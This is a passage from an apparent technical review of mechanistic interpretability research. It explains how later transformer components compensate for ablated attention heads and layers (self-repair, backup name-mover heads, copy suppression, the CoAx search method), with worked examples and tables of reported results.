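Intermediate layers can also make the loss larger. Suppose $u$ contributes 3.0 to the score, and an MLP layer that reads $u$'s output contributes another 1.5. Deleting $u$ also removes the MLP layer's 1.5, so $\Delta c_m$ is −1.5 and the score falls by 4.5, which means $u$'s contribution understates its effect. Ahmad and colleagues call units that pass a signal on in this way relays, and found 16 among their 68 responsive units.

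In the extreme case, a head affects the score through a token even though its contribution through that token is zero. In the IOI circuit, the duplicate-token heads affect the name-movers through the S-inhibition heads, so the last token's vector contains the S-inhibition heads' output but not what the duplicate-token heads wrote at the second "John". Chen and colleagues found duplicate-token heads among the credited inputs to the name-movers' queries in only 5% of their traces, but to the S-inhibition heads' values in 95%. A researcher who looked only at direct inputs to the name-movers would usually miss the duplicate-token heads.

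Amplification and compensation can also cancel each other. If deleting $u$ raises one component's contribution to the score by 1.5 and lowers another's by 1.5, the score falls by exactly $u$'s contribution. So even when the contribution equals the total effect, the deletion may have changed what the layers in between compute.

### Three things "causal effect" can mean

So far the target has been a later head's score, but researchers usually care about what the model predicts. A claim that $u$ "causes" something could refer to any of these targets:

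| Target | What may respond to the ablation | Result in the backup case |
|---|---|---|
| Later score, everything else fixed | Nothing | Falls by 3.0 |
| Later score, intermediate layers responding | Components between $u$ and the later head | Falls by 1.0 |
| Model's output | Everything after $u$ | Unknown from the score alone |

The contribution matches the direct effect on the score, but the total effect can be several times smaller, as the backup and erasure cases show. Even knowing the total effect on the score is not enough to determine the effect on the output, partly because the score still passes through the softmax.

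GPT-2 small divides attention scores by 8 before the softmax. If the competing scores stay the same, an 8-point fall in the undivided score lowers an attention weight from 0.5 to about 0.27, but from 0.998 only to about 0.995. Small weights are also hard to move. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that a weight $\alpha$ becomes large only once the score entering the softmax rises by about $\log(1/\alpha)$. For a weight of 0.001, that is a rise of roughly 55 points before the division.

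The attention weight also depends on the competing scores, so Franco and colleagues test whether removing a set of signals pushes the weight below a threshold. On IOI in GPT-2 small, their traces averaged 154 edges, compared with 639 for an earlier method that worked on scores before the softmax. This suggests that many contributions to a score were irrelevant to where the head attended, although the newer method also defined its signals more narrowly, which probably explains some of the reduction.

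The output can even move in the opposite direction from what one would expect from the score. Franco and Crovella removed upstream heads' signals from the input of name-mover 9.6 at the last token, without editing any other head's input. The head's attention score fell, as expected from the contributions, but the model got better at the task, and it improved more when the score fell further. When they instead removed the signals from the upstream heads' outputs, so that every later layer received the change, performance fell. They suggest that 9.6 may have a different role from the other name-movers. For connections into name-mover 10.0 through the "Mary" token, editing only that head's input lowered performance in proportion to the fall in the score, as expected.

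Other heads can also preserve the output when one head's attention changes. To stop Claude 3.5 Haiku from completing "Aunt" with "Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to alter the attention of roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many. They attribute this to later heads, which start attending to "Sally" when the altered heads stop. An experiment on one head could therefore change that head's attention score as predicted without changing the model's answer.

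Contributions can still help predict effects on the output. Chen and colleagues used 1,000 sentences to measure how much each component's contributions to later heads varied between source tokens. They then removed the component from the inputs of all later attention layers and recorded how much worse the model predicted text. The two measures ranked the components within a layer similarly, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.96 across their tests on models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. But a ranking averaged over many sentences gives little information about the size of one head's effect in one sentence.

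The contribution also doesn't show which components matter for a particular task. Layer-0 components received high credit on IOI sentences and nearly as much on matched sentences without a repeated name. Known circuit heads in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the credited inputs 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the matched sentences. Chen and colleagues compare the layer-0 components to a bias term because they contribute about the same amount whether or not the task is present.

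## How much later layers compensate for an ablation

Researchers have measured how later components respond to an ablation in real models, but they nearly always measure the effect on the output logits rather than on a later head's attention scores. Compensation at the logits is common but usually partial, and it is hard to predict for a given head and token.

### Ablating whole attention layers

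McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball". For each of the model's 32 attention layers, they compared the direct effect, measured as the layer's logit contribution, with the total effect of resample-ablating the layer's whole output. They measured both at the last token, on the logit of the model's top-ranked word.

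For most prompts and layers, the direct effect was larger than the total effect. The researchers had expected the total effect to be at least as large, since removing a layer takes away its own contribution and may also break whatever later layers build on it. The two measures also correlated poorly in all but the late layers.

To find what had made up the difference, McGrath and colleagues compared every later layer's logit contribution before and after an ablation. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers barely changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Many later MLP layers also lowered the top word's logit by less after the ablation.

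They then ablated every layer on every prompt and added up the changes in the later layers' contributions. This sum is the logit version of $\sum_m \Delta c_m$ from the previous section. For ablated layers in the middle of the network, where compensation was strongest, it offset about 70% of the loss. Ablating a middle layer that contributed 2 logits would therefore lower the final logit by only about 0.6. For every layer past the 13th, compensation grew by less than one logit for each logit of direct effect, so on average it offset only part of the loss.

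At layer 23, the relationship between direct effect and compensation accounted for 92% of the variance. Compensation at that layer was predictable because it was proportionally larger on prompts where the layer contributed more. The 92% figure does not measure how much of the loss was recovered.

Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because later layers depend on their output. The last layers' effects were almost entirely direct, because few layers come after them to respond. Ranking layers by total effect alone would therefore tend to underrate the middle ones.

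### Ablating single heads on ordinary text

A whole layer is a large thing to remove, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda repeated the measurement with single heads on The Pile, the training text of an open family of models called Pythia. They resample-ablated one head at a time and recorded the logit of the correct next token. They measured self-repair as in the previous section, as $\Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$, where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's own direct effect. The replacement output comes from unrelated text and usually does little for the correct token, so $\Delta\text{DE}$ is roughly minus the head's original direct effect. For the head in their example, which has a direct effect of 0.5, the possible outcomes include these:

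| Change in the logit | Self-repair | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | No compensation |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial compensation |
| 0 | 0.5 | Full compensation |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | Overshoot: the correct token's logit ends up higher than before |
| −0.7 | −0.2 | Breakage: later components do worse without the head |

Rushing and Nanda tested models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. They used one million tokens for the Pythia models and the two smaller GPT-2 models, and fewer for the rest. For each head, they averaged over the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was highest, because most heads have a sizeable direct effect on only a few tokens and an average over all tokens would mostly cover cases with nothing to repair. The averages therefore don't describe a head's typical behaviour.

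Many heads in the later layers of these models showed self-repair, even in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where no head or MLP layer follows and only the final LayerNorm can change. The repair was again incomplete, so ablating a head usually still left a small but noticeable loss.

The amount of repair varies widely from token to token. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 individual tokens for heads 22.11 and 20.6 of Pythia-410M. Both heads showed repair on average, but on some tokens there was hardly any, and on others the model did better without the head. Head 20.14 often had a substantial direct effect, but the change in the logit showed no clear relationship to it.

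So a researcher can't use McGrath and colleagues' 70% as a correction factor and multiply a contribution by 0.3 to get the total effect. Rushing and Nanda explicitly reject rules of that kind. They also avoid summarising repair as a fraction of the direct effect, because small direct effects produce absurdly large fractions.

They are less worried about the search for circuits. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so an important head can lose a good part of its measured effect and still stand out. Borderline heads are more of a problem, particularly if later layers compensate much more for ablating some of them than others.

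### Compensation in larger models

More recent measurements on the IOI task suggest that larger models restore less of the loss. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, compared six Pythia models, all of which saw the same training data in the same order. In each model they zero-ablated heads that do the name-movers' job of retrieving the correct name. Removing a fixed number of heads would have damaged some models more than others, so they adjusted the ablation to take away a direct contribution of roughly 0.8 logits each time. These are the results on 2,000 new prompts, with the last column calculated from the other two:

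| Model size | Contribution removed | Fall in logit difference | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

The negative falls mean that the three smallest models favoured the correct name slightly more after the ablation. The researchers found the same contrast for a smaller loss of 0.5 logits, where the smallest model restored about 0.55 logits and the largest about 0.12.

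The heads of the largest model still responded. When Gupta and colleagues held the most responsive ones at their normal output, the fall grew from 0.58 to 0.88 logits. Yet the attention heads' contributions had risen by only 0.07 logits in total, so a small net response doesn't show that little changed inside the model. Increases in some heads may have largely cancelled decreases in others, but the study did not test this.

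Model size alone can't explain how much later layers compensate. The Chinchilla model restored about 70% of the loss at its middle layers, while the Pythia model of almost the same size restored 32%. The two experiments differ in task, type of ablation and how much of the model they removed, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. The trend in the table also comes from one task and one trained model of each size.

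### From logits to attention scores

Rushing and Nanda call their focus on direct effects on the logits a strong limitation. McGrath and colleagues left open whether later layers also replace the features that an ablated layer would have supplied to the rest of the network. Applying these results to attention scores is therefore an inference.

Part of that inference is sound. If ablating layer 18 increases layer 20's contribution to a logit, layer 20's output vector at the token where the logit is computed must have changed. Every head from layer 21 onwards that attends from or to that token receives the changed vector, so its attention scores may change.

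We can't infer the size or even the sign of the change in an attention score from how much later layers restore a logit, because the score and the logit depend on different directions in the residual stream. Suppose an ablated head wrote the vector (3, 2), the logit depends only on the first number, and a later head's score depends only on the second. A backup that writes (3, 0) restores the logit completely but leaves the score 2 points short. A different backup could restore the score without changing the logit.

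Fewer components can also compensate for an ablation's effect on an attention score than for its effect on the logits, because the model computes the score before the remaining layers have run. In McGrath and colleagues' example, the response in layer 20 comes too late to affect any score in layers 19 or 20. In the IOI circuit, a single MLP layer separates S-inhibition head 8.6 from name-mover 9.9. Head 8.6's contribution to 9.9's score may therefore be closer to its total effect on that score than the logit experiments would suggest, though those experiments don't test this.

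However, even neighbouring layers can interact strongly. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, in five of seven model families, each layer's output tends to partly oppose the output of the layer just before it. They compared whole output vectors, so their result doesn't depend on the logits. GPT-2 didn't show this pattern, so results from GPT-2 small may not apply to newer models.

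The logit experiments measure how components at the source token affect the prediction of the next word. But a later head may attend to that token for another reason, such as a name there being a repeat. If an ablation removes that information, later layers could compensate for the loss fully or not at all without any visible effect on the logits at that position.

The method may also have biased the search for compensating components. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the ones found so far are all in late layers because logit contributions become less informative further from the output. If they are right, the lack of known examples in early layers is only weak evidence that early layers don't compensate.

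### Why self-repair might exist

Self-repair looks wasteful because it seems to use parameters to protect a model against losing a layer, which never happens in normal use. Wang and colleagues suspected that it came from dropout, a training technique that randomly sets activations to zero so that a network can't rely too heavily on any of them. Dropout may strengthen self-repair in models that use it, but it can't be a necessary cause, because McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a model trained without it.

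McGrath and colleagues conjectured that "natural dropout" could substitute for deliberate dropout. If training occasionally breaks a component by accident, a network with some spare capacity would suffer less. Nobody has yet observed such breakages during training.

An ablation can put the model into a state that no real input would produce. Rushing and Nanda raise the possibility that some of what looks like repair is an accident of how the model behaves in that state. The part due to LayerNorm seems to be this kind of side effect.

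It probably isn't the full explanation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that removing the three heads that normally do the task identified the known backup heads well, while removing other sets of three that did similar damage identified them no better than chance. Gupta and colleagues also saw compensation without removing any heads. They rounded the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M to 4-bit precision, using deliberately crude settings. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54.

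Ahmad and colleagues describe components that work against each other even before an ablation. This would make self-repair easier to explain, because nothing new has to switch on afterward. They found the same opposition in versions of their models without instruction tuning, so it doesn't come from training a model to be an assistant. Their account doesn't explain why training produces components that oppose each other.

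#### The iterative inference hypothesis

On this view, the residual stream holds a draft of the final answer, and each layer tends to improve it. Rushing and Nanda apply the idea to name-moving. Earlier components write a signal that name-moving is needed. The first head capable of it moves the name and probably also writes a signal that the task is done. If a researcher ablates that head, the first signal remains without the second, so a later capable head moves the name instead.

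Several observations fit this explanation. The backup name-movers are mostly in later layers than the heads they replace, and Rushing and Nanda found that they also move names in ordinary text. Some heads also respond to their own output. When the researchers added three times the output of head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium to that head's input, its direct effect fell, as expected if the output signals that the task is done. The direct effect of other heads rose, however, which fits the explanation less well.

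In another test, they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name-movers normally receive, and the backups began moving names. This test is not fully independent of the ablation evidence, because the swap removes everything that the layers in between wrote, including the name-movers' output, and so is itself a large ablation.

Experiments on whole layers give the hypothesis some indirect support. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) summarises work by Lad and colleagues in which models were sensitive to skipping early and late layers but not middle ones. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) cites self-repair as evidence for iterative inference, but the same observation can't also independently confirm that iterative inference explains self-repair.

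The hypothesis is hard to reconcile with circuits whose parts depend on each other in sequence. S-inhibition heads, for example, perform a specialised function that other layers can't easily repeat. Rushing and Nanda also had the impression that self-repair doesn't occur for induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to what followed it. However, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) found that ablating a model's five strongest induction heads removed anywhere from 3.6% of its gain on repeated text, in GPT-2 large, to 63.7%, in another model. A small loss alone doesn't establish self-repair, because other induction heads may already have been producing much of the gain.

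#### Redundancy in the training data

Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) argue in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* that this compensation arises from the data. Different parts of a text often provide evidence about the same underlying fact, such as its topic. On their account, a model learns separate components to use these pieces of evidence, so if one component is ablated, others can still supply the same conclusion.

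The researchers tested this with pairs of small six-layer transformers. In each pair, one model trained on hierarchical data, where each sequence had 16 segments and the token at the end of a segment depended on two hidden variables, one for that segment and one for the whole sequence. The other model trained on data with similar surface statistics but no variable for the whole sequence. Across ten pairs, ablating a head produced clear compensation only in the models trained on hierarchical data. When the researchers ablated whole layers, the difference between the two groups of models was weak and was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

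A larger experiment had a similar result. A 17-million-parameter model trained on text from an artificial grammar showed even more compensation than OLMo-1B, a natural-language model. A model trained on text with only short-range dependencies showed no compensation.

This is some of the best evidence on where self-repair comes from, because the researchers controlled the training data. However, the comparison data gave the models less to infer, so their heads may have contributed less to begin with. The mathematical argument is also less decisive than the experiments. Rohweder and colleagues prove that ablating one of two redundant units does not lower support for the correct token on average, which is more repair than most studies find. But they assume that the ablated unit adds roughly nothing on average once the other units have contributed, which is close to assuming that the model doesn't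 need it.

Models can also recover from damaged inputs. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small attention-only transformers on clean number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then corrupted some of the numbers. With 40% of the positions corrupted, the larger model still predicted the next number correctly half the time. A model can therefore become tolerant of damage without being trained on it, which makes natural dropout seem less necessary.

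Garg and Beck are right to treat this as a separate problem from repair after an ablation, because the intact numbers still determine the answer. They also ablated heads while the model processed corrupted sequences. Removing up to all eight heads in one layer left accuracy close to normal, but they averaged this result over layers, which could hide a single layer that matters a lot.

Redundant data and iterative inference are compatible explanations. The data could give a model several routes to the same answer, and a shared residual stream could let later heads do less when an earlier one has already supplied that answer. The effect of model size is less clear. Rohweder and colleagues expect redundancy to grow as models get larger, whereas Gupta and colleagues found that net repair on IOI shrinks. Both could be true if larger models spread the response across more heads. In Pythia, one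 head accounted for 90% of the positive attention response in the 1-billion-parameter model, while it took 34 heads to do so in the 12-billion-parameter model.

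## Which heads take over, and how

Most of what researchers know about how heads replace one another comes from the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, where name-movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 normally raise the logit of "Mary". Ablating them makes some later heads copy "Mary" more strongly and others stop lowering its logit. Both responses occur largely because the name-movers' output no longer raises or lowers the later heads' attention scores for "Mary".

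### How researchers found the backup heads

Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all three known name-movers at once to check whether they had missed any, since most types of head in their circuit came in several copies. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated their path patching search on the ablated model, heads that had only a slight effect before the ablation had become the main contributors to the answer.

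Wang and colleagues called a head a backup name-mover if it had no other role in the circuit and affected the logit difference by more than 2% after the ablation. Eight heads met both conditions. They describe this choice as arbitrary and say the exact selection makes little difference to how the circuit behaves.

The eight heads share a name but don't all behave the same way. Four of them (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) attend to "Mary" and copy it, as the name-movers do. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and copy both. Head 11.2 attends more to the first "John", and 9.7 attends to the second.

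Two of the backup heads, 9.0 and 9.7, can't have changed their output in response to the ablation. Heads in the same layer work independently, so these two receive no input from 9.6 or 9.9, and 10.0 is in a later layer. Their measured effect on the logits could still grow, because later MLP layers and the final LayerNorm might process the same output differently. The four backups in layer 10 can respond to the loss of 9.6 and 9.9, but not to the loss of 10.0, which is in their own layer.

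The ablation also changed the two negative name-movers, 10.7 and 11.10. They lowered the logit of "Mary" by less than before, and 10.7 began to raise the logit difference. Wang and colleagues could not explain why any of these heads responded.

### Copy suppression

*Copy Suppression* supplied an explanation for the negative heads. It describes what head 10.7 does across ordinary text, using prompts such as "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war":

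1. **Copying.** Earlier components raise the logit of "love" because the word has already appeared in the text.
2. **Attention.** Their output becomes part of head 10.7's query at the last token. The query matches the key at the earlier "love", so the head attends to it.
3. **Suppression.** The head writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

In an IOI sentence, the name-mover heads copy "Mary". If a researcher ablates them, the negative heads' queries match "Mary" much less, so the negative heads attend to "Mary" less and lower its logit less, which doesn't require any mechanism that detects the ablation.

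The researchers checked the attention and suppression steps against head 10.7's weights for every token in the vocabulary. They built a query from the direction that raises one token's logit. For 96% of tokens, the key with the highest score belonged to that token. They then calculated what the head would write if it attended to a single token. For 85% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed.

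*Copy Suppression* also tests the explanation on ordinary text by removing everything from the head's output except copy suppression. The remaining output preserved 77% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions, so suppressing the correct name in IOI is probably a by-product of a more general behaviour. The paper's 2024 version reports similar heads in other model families, including a Pythia model with about 6 billion parameters.

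To measure how much self-repair this explains, the researchers compared each later component's contribution to the logit difference before and after ablating the name-movers. If $x_c$ is component $c$'s contribution before the ablation and $y_c$ its contribution afterwards, its share of the self-repair is

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

where the sum runs over all components downstream of the name-movers. The two negative heads together accounted for 39%.

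The 39% is a share of the net change, so it depends on how much the other components' changes cancel. If three components changed by +0.8, +0.6 and −0.4, the net change would be 1.0 and their shares would be 80%, 60% and −40%. It is also unclear which ablation the figure describes. The researchers write that they ablated all three name-movers, but their plot labels 10.0 as one of the responding heads, so they may have ablated only 9.6 and 9.9.

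Copy suppression can also compensate for the loss of a negative head. Head 10.7 normally suppresses part of a prediction, which leaves less for head 11.10 to suppress. When the researchers ablated 10.7, 11.10 suppressed more. Up to half of 10.7's indirect effect on the model's loss (its average prediction error) ran through 11.10.

### Repair through attention scores

The name-movers' output raises the logit of "Mary", and later heads also use it to compute their queries. To measure its influence on the negative heads, the researchers replaced it, only in those heads' input, with the name-movers' output on a sentence with three unrelated names. On average, head 10.7 then gave "Mary" only 0.08 more attention than the first "John", and for head 11.10 the difference was 0.0006, so almost all of their preference for "Mary" had come from the name-movers.

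The researchers also split head 10.7's attention score into contributions, much as in the calculation described earlier. They took the score for "Mary" minus the score for the first "John":

$$\Delta s = \mathbf{x}_i^\top\, \Omega\, (\mathbf{x}_{\text{Mary}} - \mathbf{x}_{\text{John}})$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_i$ is the vector at the last token. The largest terms paired the outputs of heads 9.6 and 9.9 at the last token with the output of the first MLP layer at the two names. The contributions to 10.7's attention score therefore show which heads' removal will weaken its suppression.

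Backup heads respond in the opposite direction, and they also have the opposite effect on the logit, so both kinds of head end up helping "Mary":

| Head type | Effect of the name-movers on its attention to "Mary" | What it does to the logit of "Mary" | After the name-movers are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Raises it | Lowers it | Attends less, so lowers the logit less |
| Backup | Lowers it | Raises it | Attends more, so raises the logit more |

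The evidence for the backup row comes mainly from the weights. The researchers calculated how a name-mover's output after copying each of 141 names would affect a later head's scores for all 141. The copied name tended to get one of the highest scores from negative heads and one of the lowest from backup heads.

An invented example shows how a negative contribution can suppress a backup head. Suppose the backup head can attend to only two tokens, "Mary" with a score of 16 and the first token of the prompt with a score of 32. The score for "Mary" includes a contribution of −24 from a name-mover. After the division by 8 and the softmax, "Mary" gets an attention weight of 0.12. Without the name-mover, the score for "Mary" is 40 and its weight is 0.73, so the backup head copies about six times as much from "Mary".

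The −24 appears in a list of contributions to the backup head's attention score, but not in a list of contributions to the logits. A researcher would calculate the first list, which shows why the backup head contributes little, only if they already suspected that head.

It is less clear which part of the name-movers' output later heads respond to. The simplest version of copy suppression predicts that they respond to the part that raises the logit of "Mary". But removing that part made little difference to how most backup heads responded, and for head 10.7, the rest of the output mattered slightly more. The researchers don't know what the rest represents. Rushing and Nanda suggested a signal to later heads that the name has already been moved. The rest of the output could include such a signal, but neither study identified one.

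### Searching for backups by ablating twice

Wang and colleagues measured how heads affected the answer they knew the model should give. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (CoAx) is a more general search that does not require a correct answer. The researcher chooses a primary set $S$, the heads whose replacements they want to find. The method then measures the effect of ablating every other head twice, once with $S$ present and once with $S$ removed.

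Let $z_0$ be the logits in the unmodified model, and let $z_M$ be the logits after ablating a set of heads $M$. For a candidate head $u$, the two effects are

$$\delta z_u = z_0 - z_{\{u\}}, \qquad \delta z_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}$$

The candidate's score is the growth in the size of its effect:

$$\text{score}_u = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

The function $\mathcal{E}$ measures how much a change in the logits affects the model's predictions. It is the variance of the change across the vocabulary, weighted by each token's probability in the unmodified run and averaged over prompts. Adding the same number to every logit leaves every probability unchanged, and $\mathcal{E}$ is zero in that case.

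The subtraction prevents heads from ranking highly just because they are always important. A head with an effect of 5 in both conditions scores 0, while a head whose effect grows from 0.1 to 2 scores 1.9.

The difference $\delta z_{u|S} - \delta z_u$ equals the sum of all interaction effects between $u$ and the heads in $S$, including those that involve several members of $S$ at once. This fits Vaidyanathan and colleagues' explanation that the backups score low when patched one at a time because negative interaction effects hide their importance.

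#### Why the unmodified model may not be enough

*Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that a silent backup and an irrelevant head can look identical before anyone removes the primary set. The proof constructs a small model with a backup $b$ and an irrelevant head $n$, both with an activation of 1. Its logits are

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \big[q + (1-q)\,a_b\big]\,\mathbf{w}$$

Here $q$ is 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is gone, $a_b$ is the backup's activation, and $\mathbf{w}$ is the change in the logits that the primary set normally produces. The irrelevant head does not appear in the formula. These are the possible outcomes:

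| Removed | Amount of $\mathbf{w}$ in the logits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| $b$ | 1 |
| $n$ | 1 |
| $S$ | 1 |
| $S$ and $b$ | 0 |
| $S$ and $n$ | 1 |

While the primary set $S$ is present, $(1-q)$ is zero, so the backup $b$ contributes nothing to the logits, and neither slightly changing its activation nor ablating it has any effect. The same is true of $n$. The two heads differ only after $S$ is removed, when $b$ supplies all of $\mathbf{w}$ and $n$ still contributes nothing. Any score based only on a head's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the unmodified model is therefore the same for both heads.

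This shows that such a pair can exist, but the documented backups in GPT-2 small do contribute something in a normal run. The question is whether we can use those contributions to tell these backups apart from heads that would not take over.

### What happened when the name-movers were gone

The researchers tested CoAx on IOI prompts, with the three name-movers as the primary set. Zero-ablating them lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, a loss of 11%. Wang and colleagues found a loss of 5%, but the two studies used different kinds of ablation and different prompts.

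Contributions inside the model changed much more than its output. The last row of this table is the remainder, calculated from the other figures:

| Source of the logit difference | Unmodified | Name-movers ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name-movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight documented backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.17 |
| Everything else | +0.26 | +0.22 | −0.04 |
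| Logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The documented backup heads' contribution roughly tripled, but this accounts for only about half of the total increase. The rest came from the other 133 heads, which include the two negative name-movers. This agrees with the finding in *Copy Suppression* that heads can repair the answer by suppressing it less. The documented backup heads are therefore only part of what replaces the name-movers.

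A rise in a head's contribution doesn't prove that the model depends on it. The researchers therefore removed the name-movers again, this time holding the eight backups at their normal output so that they couldn't respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, to about 1.72. The 0.57 matches the backups' normal contribution only by coincidence. The fall shows that the backups' response does support the answer, but it was only about half of the 1.11 rise in their contribution. Later heads may have compensated for part of the loss, and some of the rise may have come from LayerNorm rescaling rather than from changes in what the backups wrote.

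The backups responded gradually. When the researchers reduced the name-movers' output in steps of 25%, the average size of the backups' output rose almost linearly, by 3.8%, 7.7%, 11.4% and 15.0%. This fits Ahmad and colleagues' view that an ablation removes a restraint that was already there.

#### How well the search found the backups

CoAx ranked the 141 heads outside the primary set. The researchers scored the ranking by its AUC, which is the chance that a random backup head ranks above a random non-backup head. A random ranking has an AUC of 0.5.

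| Method | AUC for the eight documented backups |
|---|---|
| Ablating each head in the unmodified model | 0.603 |
| Best attribution method using the unmodified model | 0.665 |
| Ablating each head after removing the name-movers | 0.758 |
| Growth between the two conditions (CoAx) | 0.941 |

The AUC stayed high when the researchers froze LayerNorm's scaling. But because only eight of the 141 heads are documented backups, a ranking can have a high AUC and still place other heads near the top. The top eight heads in the CoAx ranking included four documented backups, and the top 20 included about six. Some of the other highly ranked heads may be real backups that Wang and colleagues' cut-off excluded.

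The comparison also favours CoAx to some extent, because Wang and colleagues identified the eight backups by ablating the name-movers. Ranking heads by how much their contribution to the logit difference changed after the ablation, which is close to the original method, gave a higher AUC of 0.971. Unlike CoAx, this ranking requires a known correct answer and a known competing one.

To address the problem, the researchers drew up another list of backups without removing any heads. They looked for heads that attended to "Mary" and had name-copying weights but contributed little to the answer. Five heads met these criteria, and three of them were documented backups. CoAx recovered the five with an AUC of 0.983, while ablating each head in the unmodified model gave 0.444, slightly worse than chance.

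The method used to make this list also shows that the unmodified model contains clues about which heads are backups. Ranking heads only by how much the last token attended to "Mary" identified the documented backups with an AUC of 0.96. Ranking them by how closely their output size varied with that of the name-movers gave 0.93. The proof doesn't rule out such clues, because it doesn't cover attention patterns or relationships between heads.

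A list of heads' contributions to the output doesn't show which heads would take over after an ablation. Head 10.6, one of the documented backups, contributes only 0.07 to the logit difference in a normal run, but 0.21 when the name-movers are ablated. A researcher who knows what a replacement should attend to can look for heads that do so, but still needs an ablation to confirm that they would take over.

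### Finding replacements in other circuits

Documented backups exist only for the IOI circuit, so the researchers needed a different test for other kinds of heads. They removed a primary set of heads, held one remaining head at a time at its normal output, and measured how much further performance fell. A large fall meant that the head's response had been compensating for the removed heads. They tested name-movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads, using three kinds of prompt for each.

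The CoAx ranking agreed weakly with this measure of repair in 11 of the 12 cases. The average rank correlation was +0.123, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. By head type, the average ranged from +0.03 for duplicate-token heads to +0.20 for name-movers. Name-movers can have a low correlation and a high AUC because the correlation depends on the order of all the heads, including the many that repair almost nothing. Even so, a high CoAx score is at best a reason to test a head.

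The researchers also removed four induction heads from each of eight other models and used CoAx to choose ten more heads to remove. In every model, removing these ten did more damage than removing ten random heads, with an average of 6.7 times as much across model families. Removing heads chosen by an attribution method that used only the unmodified models did 6.9 times as much damage on average, although CoAx did better in five of the eight models. Induction heads may be easier to find without removing other heads first because many of them are active at the same time.

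CoAx also can't choose the primary set. On IOI, it worked about as well when the researchers supplied only one or two of the three name-movers, but adding one unrelated head to all three lowered the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. Trying every possible set isn't practical, since GPT-2 small has 487,344 different sets of three heads. The three name-movers have large logit contributions in a single run, so a researcher can use those contributions to choose which heads to remove first, and then run the ablated model to see which heads replace them.

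## How later layers remove what earlier layers wrote

Replacement heads explain only part of the gap between a head's contribution and the effect of deleting it. Even when no head is deleted, later components may also cancel some of what a head writes. Deleting the head then removes a signal that was already mostly gone. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues suggested that some components clear parts of the residual stream so that others can use the space.

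### Why a model might clear its residual stream

The residual stream has a fixed width, but the number of components that write to it grows with every layer. In GPT-2 small, the stream is 768 numbers wide and each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons, so the 12 MLP layers together have 48 neurons for every dimension. Each neuron writes along its own direction, but at most 768 directions can all be at right angles to each other, so one component's output can distort what another reads.

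Suppose a head in layer 1 adds 5 along some direction, and only layer 2 uses it. If a component in layer 6 adds 2 along the same direction to signal something else, a head in layer 8 reads 7 and cannot separate the two signals. If a neuron in layer 5 first adds −5, the head in layer 8 reads 2.

Elhage and colleagues called this role memory management. Their evidence came from the weights. Some neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, so when they detect a direction they write its negative. Some heads attend mainly to their own token and multiply certain directions by a negative number before writing them back. These weights show that a component could remove information, but not how often it does so on real text. Elhage and colleagues also noted that such components might delete information only in some contexts.

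The residual stream may not be short of space. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a model with GPT-2 small's architecture and found that it used only about a quarter of the stream's width at any depth. If other models are similar, their later layers may delete information for some reason other than to free space, such as to keep an early guess out of the final prediction.

### Following one head's output through a small model

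In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on GELU-4L, a four-layer model with eight heads per layer and a stream 512 numbers wide. They define erasure in three steps. A component writes to the stream, later components use what it wrote, and then an erasing component reads the first component's output and writes its negative.

To measure how much of an output remains, they use the projection ratio:

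$$\text{PR}(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a} \cdot \mathbf{b}}{\lVert \mathbf{b} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\mathbf{b}$ is what the component wrote and $\mathbf{a}$ is the stream at some later point. A ratio of 1 means the full output is still present, and 0 means nothing remains along its direction. The same formula can identify erasers if $\mathbf{a}$ is instead the output of a later component. A ratio of −1 then means the later component cancels the original output completely.

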